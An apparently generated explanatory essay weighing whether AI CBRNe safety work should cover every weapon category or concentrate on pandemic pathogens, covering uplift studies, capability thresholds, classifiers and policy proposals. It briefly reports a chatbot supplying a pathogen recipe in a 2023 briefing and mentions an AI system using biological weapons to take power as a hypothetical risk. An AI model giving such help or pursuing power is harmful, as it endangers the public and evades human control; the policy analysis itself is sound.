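# Whether AI safety work should cover all CBRNe threats or concentrate on the most severe pathogens

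## What CBRNe covers and what there is to divide

CBRNe stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Developers of large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test whether their models could help someone make or use such weapons, and try to prevent it. Governments and charitable funders pay for some of the same work. Money, experts and computing power are limited, and specialists disagree about which weapons should get most of these resources.

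A safety team at one of these companies could spend its entire testing budget for a year on a laboratory trial in virology. People with little training would attempt harmless standard procedures, half of them with an AI model to consult and half with only the internet. The trial would need months of supervision and enough participants for a difference between the groups to be meaningful. Alternatively, the team could spend the money on five smaller tests, one per category, each made up of written questions and a few days of probing by a specialist. The trial would give a fairly solid answer about biological weapons but none about the other four categories. The smaller tests would show roughly where the model is strong, but good written answers do not prove that the person reading them could carry out the work. Which option is better depends on how the weapons differ and how much of the work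 on one carries over to the rest.

### The five categories

The word "biological" covers two kinds of weapon that need separate treatment. A pandemic pathogen spreads from person to person well enough to cause a pandemic; smallpox is the usual example. An attacker has to infect only the first few victims, and the eventual toll then depends on the disease and on how quickly health authorities respond. A non-transmissible agent, such as anthrax or the toxin ricin, harms only the people directly exposed to it, so the attacker has to reach every victim. The table therefore lists the two kinds separately, which gives it six rows.

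| Category | What does the harm | Does it spread beyond those first exposed? | Materials and controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Toxic compounds, from chlorine to nerve agents such as sarin | No; a cloud drifts and thins out | Industry uses many toxic chemicals in bulk; a treaty bans chemical weapons and restricts the main ingredients of nerve agents |
| Biological, non-transmissible | Bacteria such as anthrax, toxins such as ricin | No | Some sources occur in nature; many countries license laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents |
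| Biological, pandemic | Contagious agents such as smallpox | Yes, possibly worldwide | Smallpox no longer circulates in nature, and very few laboratories hold it; some makers of synthetic DNA screen their orders |
| Radiological | Radioactive material scattered without a nuclear explosion, as in a "dirty bomb" | Not from person to person, though contaminated ground stays hazardous | Hospitals and industry use radioactive sources; the strictness of licensing varies by country |
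| Nuclear | A fission or fusion explosion | Fallout drifts past the area of the blast | Enriched uranium or plutonium, which states guard closely |
| Explosive | Conventional and improvised bombs | No | Many ingredients have ordinary uses, and controls are partial |

The line between the two biological rows is not perfectly sharp. *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011) contrasts anthrax, which is not contagious and responds to antibiotics, with plague, which spreads much more easily, and with smallpox, which is contagious and which doctors usually cannot treat after infection. Biosecurity researcher David Manheim makes the general point that "biorisk is not one thing" (quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*).

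The plausible number of deaths is harder to put in a table because several categories lack good data. The evidence is clearest for nuclear weapons, which have been used in war twice. Enemark gives 68,000 deaths for the Hiroshima bomb alone. Explosives are the only category that terrorists use routinely. Their attacks usually kill a few people or a few dozen, but occasionally far more, as when the 1995 Oklahoma City truck bomb killed 168. There is almost no data on deaths from radiological weapons, because no state or group is known to have set off a dirty bomb in an attack.

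Chemical weapons have a long history of use, but terrorists have killed relatively few people with them. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* counts 353 incidents over those five decades, with 44 deaths and 996 injuries. Figures conflict for the best-known incident, the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. The study attributes seven deaths and 500 injuries to it, whereas The Irish Times, in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), reports 13 deaths and thousands of injuries. States have killed far more people. Iraq's 1988 attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, which combined chemical and conventional munitions, killed up to 5,000. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, point to Russia's continuing use of chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine.

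Biological attacks are rarer, and their known death tolls are small. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. In 1984 members of a cult in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella, which made 751 people ill but killed nobody. In 1763 the British commander Jeffery Amherst plotted to infect Native Americans with smallpox, which is contagious, but historians cannot say how many of the deaths that followed came from his plan rather than other outbreaks. Past use therefore provides very little evidence about contagious agents, which have the widest range of possible deaths.

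In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, a body that advised the US Congress, compared attacks on a city the size of Washington. It estimated that sarin sprayed by an aircraft would kill 300 to 8,000 people and that anthrax would kill 130,000 to three million. The upper figure for anthrax exceeds the office's estimate for a one-megaton hydrogen bomb. Enemark complains that officials and academics still cite these numbers without the office's own warning that they rest on "somewhat arbitrary assumptions". The comparison also doesn't show what a contagious agent would do, because anthrax isn't contagious.

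A category's name can cover several kinds of event, which is another reason to read records of past attacks with care. *50 Years of Terrorism against the Nuclear Industry* found 91 attacks between 1970 and 2020, with 19 deaths. The targets were power stations, transport and scientists, and the attackers most often used bombs. None of the attacks used a nuclear weapon. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, call the use of CBRN weapons rare but a continuing concern because of the mass casualties they could cause. Both points matter to the dispute over priorities, in which one side argues from frequency and the other from the worst case.

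### How such different weapons came to share a name

The grouping began in 1948, when a United Nations commission on conventional armaments defined "weapons of mass destruction" to mark off what lay outside its mandate. The definition covered atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable effect. According to Enemark, the phrase almost always meant nuclear weapons for the next four decades, and it came to include chemical and biological weapons in ordinary political speech only around the Gulf War of 1991.

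Domestic Preparedness, a trade publication, lists NBC (nuclear, biological, chemical) and ABC (atomic, biological, chemical) as military forerunners of "CBRN". That term became common in the late 1990s, when American officials were worrying about terrorists rather than armies. The final "e", for explosives, spread mainly among emergency managers. It suits their work because the same crews may respond whether a bomb or a gas has injured people. It has less to do with how anyone makes the weapon, which is what an AI developer has to test.

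American criminal law applied the older term, "weapon of mass destruction", even more broadly. Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, was convicted of using one, and Richard Reid pleaded guilty to attempting to use one, a shoe bomb. Enemark cites a 2006 survey that found more than 40 definitions of the term.

Several specialists think grouping these weapons together does harm. Enemark argues that it exaggerates chemical weapons, misdescribes biological ones and draws attention away from nuclear weapons, which he considers the only ones certain to cause mass destruction. Franklin, in *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem*, warns that US agencies treat WMD, CBRN and CBRNE as synonyms and so risk poor coordination when they prepare for an incident. Arnold and Mauroni call "weapons of mass destruction" a "floating signifier", a term that people can attach to almost anything, and their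 latest example is the classification of fentanyl as such a weapon. These objections support assessing each weapon separately, but they are not reasons to favour pandemic pathogens. Enemark, who wrote before large language models existed, thought mass deaths the least likely outcome of a biological attack.

The same blurring occurs in research on AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives all CBRN risks one profile and classes their reach as "internalized", meaning the consequences fall mostly on those directly involved. This is hard to reconcile with a contagious disease. The paper then works through a single biological scenario that ends with measures to limit a pandemic. Its historical parallel is the anthrax letters, although anthrax does not spread between people.

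### The resources and what they can share

Work on any of these weapons starts with a threat model, an explicit account of who might attack, with what, by which steps, and where AI would help. Chin notes that the term implies a human adversary, whereas "risk modelling" also covers accidents. The kind of AI help that matters depends on the adversary. A lone novice may need basic explanations that an expert would find useless, and a state laboratory may gain more from a specialised design tool than from a chatbot. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, object that companies have built their work around the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglected states and organised groups.

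Developers then try to measure uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with an AI model than with the internet and other existing tools. Capability evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, and they range from question sets to laboratory trials. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form of a human uplift study. One group of participants plans an attack on paper using only the internet, another group also has a language model, and experts grade both sets of plans for accuracy and completeness. The difference in grades is the estimate of uplift, and it depends on the baseline. A model that helps a novice much more than a web search does may add little for a trained chemist with textbooks, so the paper recommends different comparisons for different attackers.

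Results of this kind inform a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Raman and colleagues propose one version, which a model crosses if it raises an attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage of a CBRN attack. The rule is clear, but it treats a 25-point gain towards releasing an industrial chemical the same as a 25-point gain towards releasing a pandemic pathogen. A developer who cares about the size of the harm would have to set separate thresholds for different threats.

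Safeguards are measures against misuse of a model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and many also run classifiers, which are separate models that read inputs and outputs and block a defined class of content. According to The Irish Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also monitor account behaviour and vet users who ask for access to advanced capabilities. All this takes computing power, both to run tests and to check traffic once a model is in service. It also takes virologists, chemists, nuclear engineers and people who know how terrorist groups work. Outside the companies, research grants and public budgets pay for independent tests, data on past attacks, and defences such as vaccines and protective equipment.

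Some of these resources can serve every category. A system that checks customers' identities works equally well for chemists and virologists. Security against model theft, software for running evaluations, and the statistical methods used in uplift studies can also be shared. So can the infrastructure around a classifier, although the classifier itself needs a definition of forbidden content and a set of examples for each kind of weapon. Data on past attacks can inform all the threat models, so the decline of one such source affects work on every category. Arnold and Mauroni report that in 2024 the US government stopped funding the University of Maryland's portal on CBRN use by violent groups, and that the team can no longer maintain the database.

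Knowledge of one CBRNe field carries over poorly to the others. As Hersman and Nelson stress, making an improvised explosive, a chemical weapon and a virus involves different technical steps. A model's score on virology is therefore a poor guide to its ability in the other fields, and each field needs its own test questions and graders. Some of the relevant knowledge is also classified, so companies can't get it just by hiring experts and need a government willing to share it.

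Money and computing power can go to any category, but whatever is spent on a virology trial can't be used for the others. Priorities therefore conflict least where one system protects against every category, as account monitoring may, and most over laboratory trials and scarce experts.

One approach is to concentrate most of the effort on pandemic pathogens, because a contagious agent could kill millions after a single release. A broader approach is to develop substantial tests and safeguards for every CBRNe category, because the technical steps differ and the less deadly weapons may be more likely to be used. A third is to provide basic protection in every category and reserve the deepest work for pandemic pathogens. Sceptics such as Arnold and Mauroni question the threat itself and think governments should address the weapons that states already hold and use before planning for hypothetical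 AI-enabled attacks.

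## The case for concentrating on pandemic pathogens

Supporters of concentration accept that nerve agents and dirty bombs are dangerous, but argue that limited specialists and money will prevent more harm if most go to work on diseases that could cause a pandemic. The case has five premises: contagious agents spread harm beyond the people first exposed, biological materials are becoming easier to obtain, AI supplies the know-how that biological work requires, specialists are scarce, and narrow safeguards hinder less research. To conclude that these diseases should take priority, supporters must also judge how much weight to give the worst outcomes.

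### The 2024 paper and what followed

The argument took its current form in a June 2024 preprint, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), mostly at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wanted evaluators to agree on which dangerous abilities to test for first. There was little agreement at the time. When the researchers compared the public statements of 12 AI developers in March 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published detailed accounts of how they tested for biological risks.

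Pannu and colleagues proposed asking whether an AI model substantially simplifies, speeds up or enables work that could cause a human pandemic, a comparable epidemic in animals or plants, or other widespread environmental harm. They single out these harms because of their scale and because there may be little chance to stop them once they have begun. The user's intention does not matter under this test, since a laboratory accident could start the same outbreak. Early studies had asked whether a chatbot helped people plan attacks with selected pathogens. Pannu and colleagues thought this question ambiguous and too narrow, and it was also hard to apply to biological AI models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences instead of ordinary text.

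The list covers seven categories of capability and comes from existing US policy on dual-use research, meaning research that could do both good and serious harm. Five concern changes to a pathogen or toxin: making it more harmful, helping it spread or persist, widening the range of hosts it can infect, helping it overcome immunity, and helping it resist treatment or detection. The other two are making a population more susceptible and recreating an extinct agent.

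Pannu and colleagues recommend that evaluators set aside lists of named pathogens. Biologists can now move traits between organisms, so a list soon goes out of date and may give false reassurance, although it remains useful for controlling access to physical samples. They also recommend against trying to test for every biological accident or crime, however small. They call that "an infeasibly large challenge" and think it would sacrifice too much knowledge and public-health preparedness.

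The paper ranks threats only within biology. It doesn't compare a pandemic with a nerve agent or a dirty bomb, so using it to set priorities across CBRNe extends its reasoning. Its list also goes beyond pandemic pathogens to include the design of toxins, which do not spread.

The peer-reviewed paper *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) uses two categories from a US government policy of May 2024. Category 1 covers dual-use research in general, including work on toxins, and Category 2 covers pathogens with pandemic potential. The paper recommends that evaluators assess both but start with Category 2, arguing that non-transmissible agents can harm large groups but are "self-limited". It acknowledges that traditional biosafety practice gives more attention to common, less serious risks. It describes testing for every misdeed as "a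 significant challenge", whereas an earlier version described it as infeasible. Only one of the AI capabilities it lists had been fully realised and validated by 2025.

The lead author, Pannu, has since applied the same reasoning to regulation. In December 2025, Pannu told a House subcommittee that only a narrow set of advanced biological models currently warranted oversight (Pannu, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, 2025). Pannu also criticised existing biosafety levels, which focus on protecting laboratory staff and so place some pathogens that could cause a pandemic in the lower tiers. In February 2026, Pannu and other researchers proposed a framework that would leave most biological data open and protect only a narrow band that materially increases the potential for misuse, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

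### Contagion multiplies the attack

Killing ten times as many people with a nerve agent takes much more of it or a much better way of dispersing it, whereas a contagious disease spreads without further effort by the attacker. In its September 2025 post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, Anthropic gives this as the first of two reasons for its concern, saying that the effects of a virus could spread far beyond the initial target, unlike those of "weapons with more local effects".

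Natural outbreaks show how many people a contagious disease can kill. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 50 to 100 million, according to *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers with social impact. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that a disease spreads by itself, whereas detection, vaccination and treatment require large numbers of people to organise quickly. He expects much of the damage to come before any response is possible.

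Contagious agents are not the only weapons that could kill millions. A nuclear war could, and so could anthrax, by the Office of Technology Assessment's upper estimate. Supporters of concentration can answer that a small group is very unlikely to get a nuclear weapon, and that the anthrax estimate is shaky. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that, among the weapons a small group might plausibly obtain, contagious agents have by far the highest possible death toll.

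Even in that form, it describes something no terrorist has done. Amodei discusses several well-known attackers, including the Unabomber, the suspected sender of the 2001 anthrax letters and Aum Shinrikyo, and notes that none used a contagious agent. He thinks they lacked the ability, but they may instead have lacked interest, and a few cases can't settle which explanation is right.

### Materials are easier to get for biology than for nuclear weapons

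Anthropic's second reason is that the physical obstacles to biological work are shrinking. Synthetic DNA has become cheaper, suppliers sell standardised kits, and basic molecular biology equipment is easy to buy. 80,000 Hours points out that scientists have already recreated poliovirus, the 1918 influenza virus and horsepox, a relative of smallpox. A future attacker therefore might not need access to one of the few laboratories that hold a dangerous virus.

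Amodei quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wrote 25 years earlier that nuclear weapons had required "effectively unavailable" raw materials. A chatbot can explain nuclear physics but can't supply enriched uranium, so a safeguard on the explanation adds little to the protection that guarded stockpiles already give. In biology, by contrast, supporters argue that limited access to materials provides less and less protection, and that most of the remaining protection comes from the difficulty of the work.

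If this is right, governments could restore the barrier directly by requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders and customers. Screening might do more than any restriction on AI models, and it would work whichever model an attacker used. Amodei supports compulsory screening but says the United States has no federal requirement for it. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 virus. He regards screening as a complement to AI safeguards, and that view is persuasive while screening remains this patchy. A well-enforced screening law would weaken the case for putting so much of the effort into AI models.

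The premise also does not distinguish biology from chemistry or explosives, because many chemical and explosive ingredients have always been easy to buy. The case for concentrating on pathogens over those weapons depends instead on the limited scale of the harm they cause. On this view, contagious agents are the only weapons that may eventually both be made from accessible materials and cause mass deaths.

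### Biology depends on know-how

Many steps in laboratory biology fail for reasons that a written protocol doesn't mention. Anthropic argues that a capable model could help with these failures in ways a website can't. The internet is full of contradictory information and offers no help when a procedure goes wrong. A model could pick out the reliable material, explain practical details that people rarely write down, and interpret results as they come in. Amodei compares this to technical support guiding someone of average ability through a complicated repair, but over weeks or months.

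Amodei also argues that someone able to release a plague today is probably a highly trained biologist with a stable life and a career to lose, while people who want to kill at random usually lack the skill and discipline. Ability and motive seldom occur together, which has protected society, and he fears that AI will give the ability to people who already have the motive. He says that this applies to any destructive activity that requires great skill, but he calls biology "by far the area I'm most worried about" because it could do so much damage and is hard to defend against.

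One objection is that novices may fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. If so, better explanations will not help them much. In reply, Anthropic cites a 2024 laboratory pilot in which participants did surprisingly well at basic tasks even with only the internet. The pilot is weak evidence about tacit knowledge because it had only eight participants and tested simple procedures. It also found no benefit from the AI model.

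Another doubt is about timing. War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence and security publication, reports that in March 2025 the US National Academies thought current limitations ruled out designing pandemic pathogens in the near term. That judgement concerns designing a pathogen, which is harder than recreating a known one, and the technology has advanced since. In the December testimony, Pannu described AI-generated genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, which researchers had built and shown to work in the laboratory. These are still a long way from a virus that could cause a human pandemic.

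Amodei considers motive the best objection. A contagious agent may infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at chosen victims, and the work takes more patience than most disturbed people have. He replies that motives change and that ideological terrorists prepare for long periods, as the September 11 hijackers did. Over several years and millions of users, one person with both the motive and the patience would be enough. This is a good case for some protection, but it is less helpful for deciding how much more to spend on pandemics than on chemical weapons, because a patient, ideological group might also choose a chemical weapon.

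In its post, Anthropic places AI-assisted biological attacks "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios". It adds in a footnote that people inside the company debate how large the risk is and whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully. Its priority therefore rests mainly on how bad an attack could be and only partly on evidence that one is likely. Anthropic does not argue in the post for neglecting other weapons. The safeguards it introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 also covered certain chemical, radiological and nuclear tasks, although the company concentrated first on biology.

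### Specialists and serious tests are scarce

A superficial test of a model's biological abilities may not help a developer decide whether to release it. Pannu and colleagues describe expert probing and human uplift trials as slow and expensive, and developers need to repeat them as models improve. Supporters of concentration conclude that splitting the budget evenly across threats may leave the deadliest one without a reliable test. Safeguards also add to running costs. Amodei says the classifiers Anthropic uses to block material related to biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models.

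Capacity outside the companies is also limited. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, from SecureBio, a non-profit that designs biological tests for AI, says that independent evaluators' access varies by developer and that companies often decide what the evaluators may test. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the think tank CSIS, warns about proposed budget cuts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the U.S. government body that tests AI models, and at its parent agency.

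Work on biological threats is fairly well funded overall, but the area that supporters of concentration care about most can still be underfunded. 80,000 Hours puts US biodefence spending at $27 billion in 2026, up from an estimated $17 billion in 2019, but says that work on the most catastrophic pandemics remains especially neglected. Christian Ruhl likewise finds in *Global catastrophic biological risks*, a guide for the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, that existing resources generally do not prioritise catastrophic scenarios.

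Concentration may free up less than its supporters hope, because expertise is specific to each field. A company that stops employing a nuclear engineer saves a salary, some computing power and some of its managers' time, but it still has to find a virologist. A rich company might be able to pay for both specialists anyway. The supporters' best reply is that money can't quickly produce more experienced virologists or more weeks of testing before a release.

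Some people outside the companies accept the trade-off. In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its main tracked categories in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected strongly to other parts of the revision, but in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* he said he could live with this change because priorities matter and biology was "by far the biggest of the four threats".

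### Narrow safeguards obstruct less science

Almost all biological research is harmless, and much of it is valuable. A model that refused to discuss viruses would frustrate vaccine researchers, medical students and hospital staff to stop a very small number of attackers. Pannu and colleagues therefore want evaluators to "use a scalpel rather than an ax". Harvard's Belfer Center describes the same tension in government regulation, which could slow biomedical research if it is excessive and permit catastrophic misuse if it is weak.

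The February 2026 data proposal is an example of a narrow safeguard, restricting only data that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads or escapes immunity. In the testimony, Pannu compares restrictions on such data with existing limits on access to health records, under which medical research continues. Controlling the data themselves matters because leaving them out of one model may achieve little. The 2024 paper describes an academic group that excluded many viral genomes from the training data of an openly released model. Within weeks, other scientists had trained the model further on the kind of data that had been left out.

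Safeguards for other weapons can also be narrow. A filter limited to the production of nerve agents might affect very few chemists, so a preference for narrow safeguards is not by itself a reason to concentrate on pandemic pathogens. Supporters can reply that each additional filter causes its own mistaken refusals and needs its own experts to maintain it, so the burden grows with the number of categories. Developers could measure how fast it grows, but Pannu and colleagues do not provide such a measurement, which leaves this the least developed part of the case.

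Narrow safeguards can also heavily burden a small group of researchers. Pannu notes that a biological model able to design a harmless virus to deliver gene therapy could also design a more dangerous one. The researchers a pandemic filter is most likely to obstruct therefore include some who develop vaccines and treatments. Vetted access for recognised laboratories would reduce the problem, but it would add paperwork and might exclude scientists at lesser-known institutions.

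### Facts, values and the long-term future

Most of these premises are empirical. Researchers can run trials to measure how much a model helps a novice, track DNA suppliers' prices and screening practices to see whether materials are getting easier to obtain, and use budgets and staffing to assess how scarce the specialists are. It is well established that contagious diseases can kill millions, but much less certain that a small group could start such an outbreak deliberately. The premise about narrow safeguards depends partly on values. Developers can count the legitimate requests that a classifier blocks, but they still have to judge how much delay to research is acceptable for a given reduction in risk.

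How to weigh a very unlikely catastrophe against smaller, more likely attacks also depends on values. If every death counts equally, one approach is to multiply the probability of each event by its expected deaths and give priority to the largest product. Others may think a government or company owes people some protection from the attacks they are most likely to face, even if those attacks would kill fewer people in total. Anthropic's post and the Johns Hopkins papers put great weight on severity, and neither relies on a particular ethical theory to justify it.

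Severity matters even more under longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should be a central moral concern, partly because there could be so many of them. A pandemic that killed everyone would cause about twice as many immediate deaths as one that killed half of humanity, but it would also prevent every later generation from existing, so longtermists consider it far more than twice as bad. 80,000 Hours takes this position and says it cares most about biological threats that could cause extinction or derail civilisation. By that standard, a chemical attack or a dirty bomb, however terrible, would almost never be comparably serious. A large nuclear war might be, so the longtermist argument still needs the premise about materials to justify setting nuclear weapons aside in AI safety work.

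Longtermists worry about a narrower threat than pandemics in general. 80,000 Hours considers a natural pandemic unlikely to cause extinction, because humanity has survived natural diseases for some 200,000 years. Its concern is engineered pathogens, since someone who wanted to cause harm could select for traits that evolution does not favour. Mirror bacteria do not fit the usual definition of a pandemic pathogen. These hypothetical organisms, built from mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules, might persist in soil and dust and infect people from there. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned against creating them. A safety team that tested only for diseases that spread from person to person could miss this threat.

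Whether any biological event could end humanity is disputed, including among people who work on the problem. 80,000 Hours notes that societies have recovered from pandemics that killed as much as half their population. Its longer report, *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, describes the main sources of evidence for such risks as "equivocal". The philosopher David Thorstad goes further in *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk*, part of a series arguing that leading estimates of existential risk are too high. 80,000 Hours replies that pandemics are a priority even if they couldn't cause extinction. COVID-19 caused about seven million recorded deaths, and better disease detection and protective equipment would help people alive today. This reply supports pandemic prevention as a whole, but without extinction risk the case loses much of the extra weight that longtermism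 was supposed to add.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, from the biosecurity team at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, treats direct extinction by disease as unlikely. Its author is more concerned about indirect routes, such as a virus that kills so many people that the survivors can't rebuild industrial civilisation, or an AI system that uses biological weapons to take power. But the essay also argues that cheap physical defences, including respirators, air filters and ultraviolet light, could remove most of the existential risk from biology. A funder who accepted both points could give pandemics the highest priority and still spend the next dollar on masks rather than on testing AI models.

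## The case for covering every category

Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson gave the clearest statement of the broader view in a TIME article in February 2026. Until January 2025, Hersman ran the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that works against weapons of mass destruction. She is now a senior research scholar at GovAI, an AI policy institute, and according to her profile there, the agency has more than 2,200 staff and over $2.4 billion in programmes. Nelson is a physician who worked on infectious disease in Australia before becoming head of biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. As a biosecurity specialist, she has little professional reason to play down pandemics. The article welcomes the AI companies' work on pandemics but objects to how little attention is left for other threats.

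The article opens with a 2023 briefing, for which the scientist and former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande took a sealed container into a government building beside the White House. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly. Casagrande said a chatbot had supplied the recipe and offered ideas about targets and weather. The briefing strongly impressed officials, but it is weak evidence of what novices could do, because Casagrande is an expert and nobody assembled the ingredients. Hersman and Nelson think the field has since fixated on a similar scenario, in which a lone attacker uses a chatbot to make a virus.

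### Who attacks, and with what

That complaint combines two questions, who the attacker is and which weapon they choose. A developer could correct the first imbalance but not the second. For example, it could study how a state laboratory might use AI to alter a virus but never test a model on chemistry.

Much of the work published in 2026 went in that direction. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises that the think tank RAND ran with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several states and non-state groups race to acquire similar weapons. By August, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) had described possible weapon makers ranging from lone wolves to state-backed actors. The charge that specialists think only about lone attackers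 is therefore weaker than it was in February. Both examples concern biology, however, so they don't weaken the charge about weapons.

Some specialists consider states the more pressing concern. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, thinks the most serious current worry is AI helping organisations that already have laboratories and experienced scientists, according to Enikos' *MI5*, a Greek report of a Guardian analysis. Lentzos reasons that AI amplifies expertise and does not replace it. Richard Moulange, a colleague of Nelson's, told 80,000 Hours that people should worry about AI helping even Russia to build something worse than nature has produced. There is also some evidence of interest among trained scientists. According to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, Anthropic reported in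 September 2026 that researchers had used its Claude model for questionable experiments on pathogens.

Other experts doubt that better tools will lead to new state programmes. An annotated bibliography from the Center for Global Security Research (2026), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, covers both positions. Kadlec wants governments to treat the spread of high-containment laboratories and secretive state-linked research as a security problem. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus respond to the more alarming accounts by arguing that advances in biotechnology do not automatically produce national weapons programmes. A government also has to want such a weapon, and AI has no obvious effect on whether it does.

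More attention to states would strengthen the case for covering chemical weapons in one respect, since states such as Iraq, at Halabja, and Russia, in Ukraine, have used them within living memory. But an army that already has a choking agent may need no help from a chatbot. A government can also run its own model, where no company's refusals or account checks would apply. Most of the useful work on states would therefore fall to intelligence agencies, diplomats and defence ministries.

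Hersman has since proposed work of that kind. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) sets out a research agenda for the US Department of War, based on five workshops with experts in AI safety and deterrence. The agenda covers state and non-state attackers across the four CBRN categories. It includes arms races and crisis management, which researchers can't measure by testing a single model.

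### Separate weapons, separate tests

Hersman and Nelson argue that a pandemic test cannot replace tests for chemical weapons, explosives or non-transmissible agents, because each weapon requires different technical steps. Researchers can check how closely a model's abilities in these fields correlate, and the answer may change from one generation of models to the next.

*Mind the Chemical Gap*, from the specialist newsletter osint4cbrne, explains how biological test results came to stand in for chemical ones. Evaluators reasonably began their testing with biology because a contagious weapon had the highest possible death toll. Some then treated biological and chemical ability as one category and used biological results to measure both. This works while the two abilities rise together, but if a model's chemistry improves faster than its biology, a combined alarm based on the biological score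 may not go off.

Existing chemical tests include ChemSafetyBench, which has more than 30,000 prompts about the properties of chemicals, their legal status and their production. According to the newsletter osint4cbrne, all the existing tests measure whether a model knows dangerous chemistry, can reason about it or refuses to discuss it, and none measures whether a model could help an analyst detect a secret weapons programme from customs records or satellite images. The newsletter proposes such a test, built on past cases that are already public, but expresses only low to moderate confidence that it would improve defenders' results. The test would be useful to inspectors, but a developer could not use it to determine whether its model is safe to release.

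The newsletter overstates its support in one place. It presents a March 2026 report from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban, as the first time a treaty body has acknowledged that biology is a poor proxy. But the commentary it cites for this dates from November 2025, before the report came out. The report's executive summary discusses the misuse of AI in chemistry but does not mention the companies' use of biology as a proxy. The argument for separate tests therefore has to rest on the technical differences between the weapons.

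### What companies publish and what governments know

Hersman and Nelson also accuse large AI companies of retreating from their safety commitments. They say that some companies publish tests of whether a model could help cause a pandemic but give no details about chemical or improvised explosive attacks. They name no company, and the charge dates from February 2026, so it may not hold for later models. A company that publishes nothing on explosives may still have run tests and kept the results private because they would be useful to an attacker. Outsiders can't tell whether it has, which makes it hard to judge whether the company has done enough.

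Their explanation is that companies probably lack the classified information needed to keep their promises. Governments know too little about what the newest models can do and do not see companies' records of suspicious behaviour by users.

Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships to combine the two kinds of information. Security-cleared staff from government, companies and outside organisations would work together to find threats that none could see alone. Hersman and Nelson admit that this would take more innovation than anything governments and companies have tried. They do not say who would pay, how a company would protect its customers' privacy, or what would happen when a company operates in countries that distrust one another.

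Britain has since built part of such an arrangement. In 2026 MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, launched an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on the UK's AI Security Institute, National Crime Agency and National Cyber Security Centre. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* quotes MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, as saying the centre will produce "all-source assessments which separate the bluster from the realities". According to the Egyptian outlet El Balad's *جهاز الأمن الداخلي البريطاني*, which cites Politico, it will help the government understand and rank AI threats, and ministers will decide how to respond. It is also meant to prevent departments from issuing conflicting assessments. All the partners named in these reports are public bodies, so the centre does not yet combine official secrets with company data as Hersman and Nelson want.

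### Likelier attacks and possible rehearsals

Hersman and Nelson want safety work to address "more probable AI-enabled threats, not just the most apocalyptic ones". They argue that the supposedly "lesser" chemical, explosive and non-transmissible weapons could still kill many people and spread chaos across countries. They give no probabilities or death tolls, so a reader can't tell whether these attacks are likely enough to make up for their smaller scale.

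Past attacks support the case for broad coverage most clearly on explosives. But a safety team needs to know how many attacks depend on help from AI, which may be far fewer than the total. If most bombers can already find what they need elsewhere, a safeguard on a chatbot will stop few of them. The argument from likelihood is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how much AI would help attackers with each type of weapon.

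They also argue that someone who explores AI for a chemical or explosive attack today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack ...". Safety systems that respond only to signs of a pandemic would miss this early warning. AI can also help people evade export controls and hide their tracks, they add, which could be useful to an attacker whatever the weapon.

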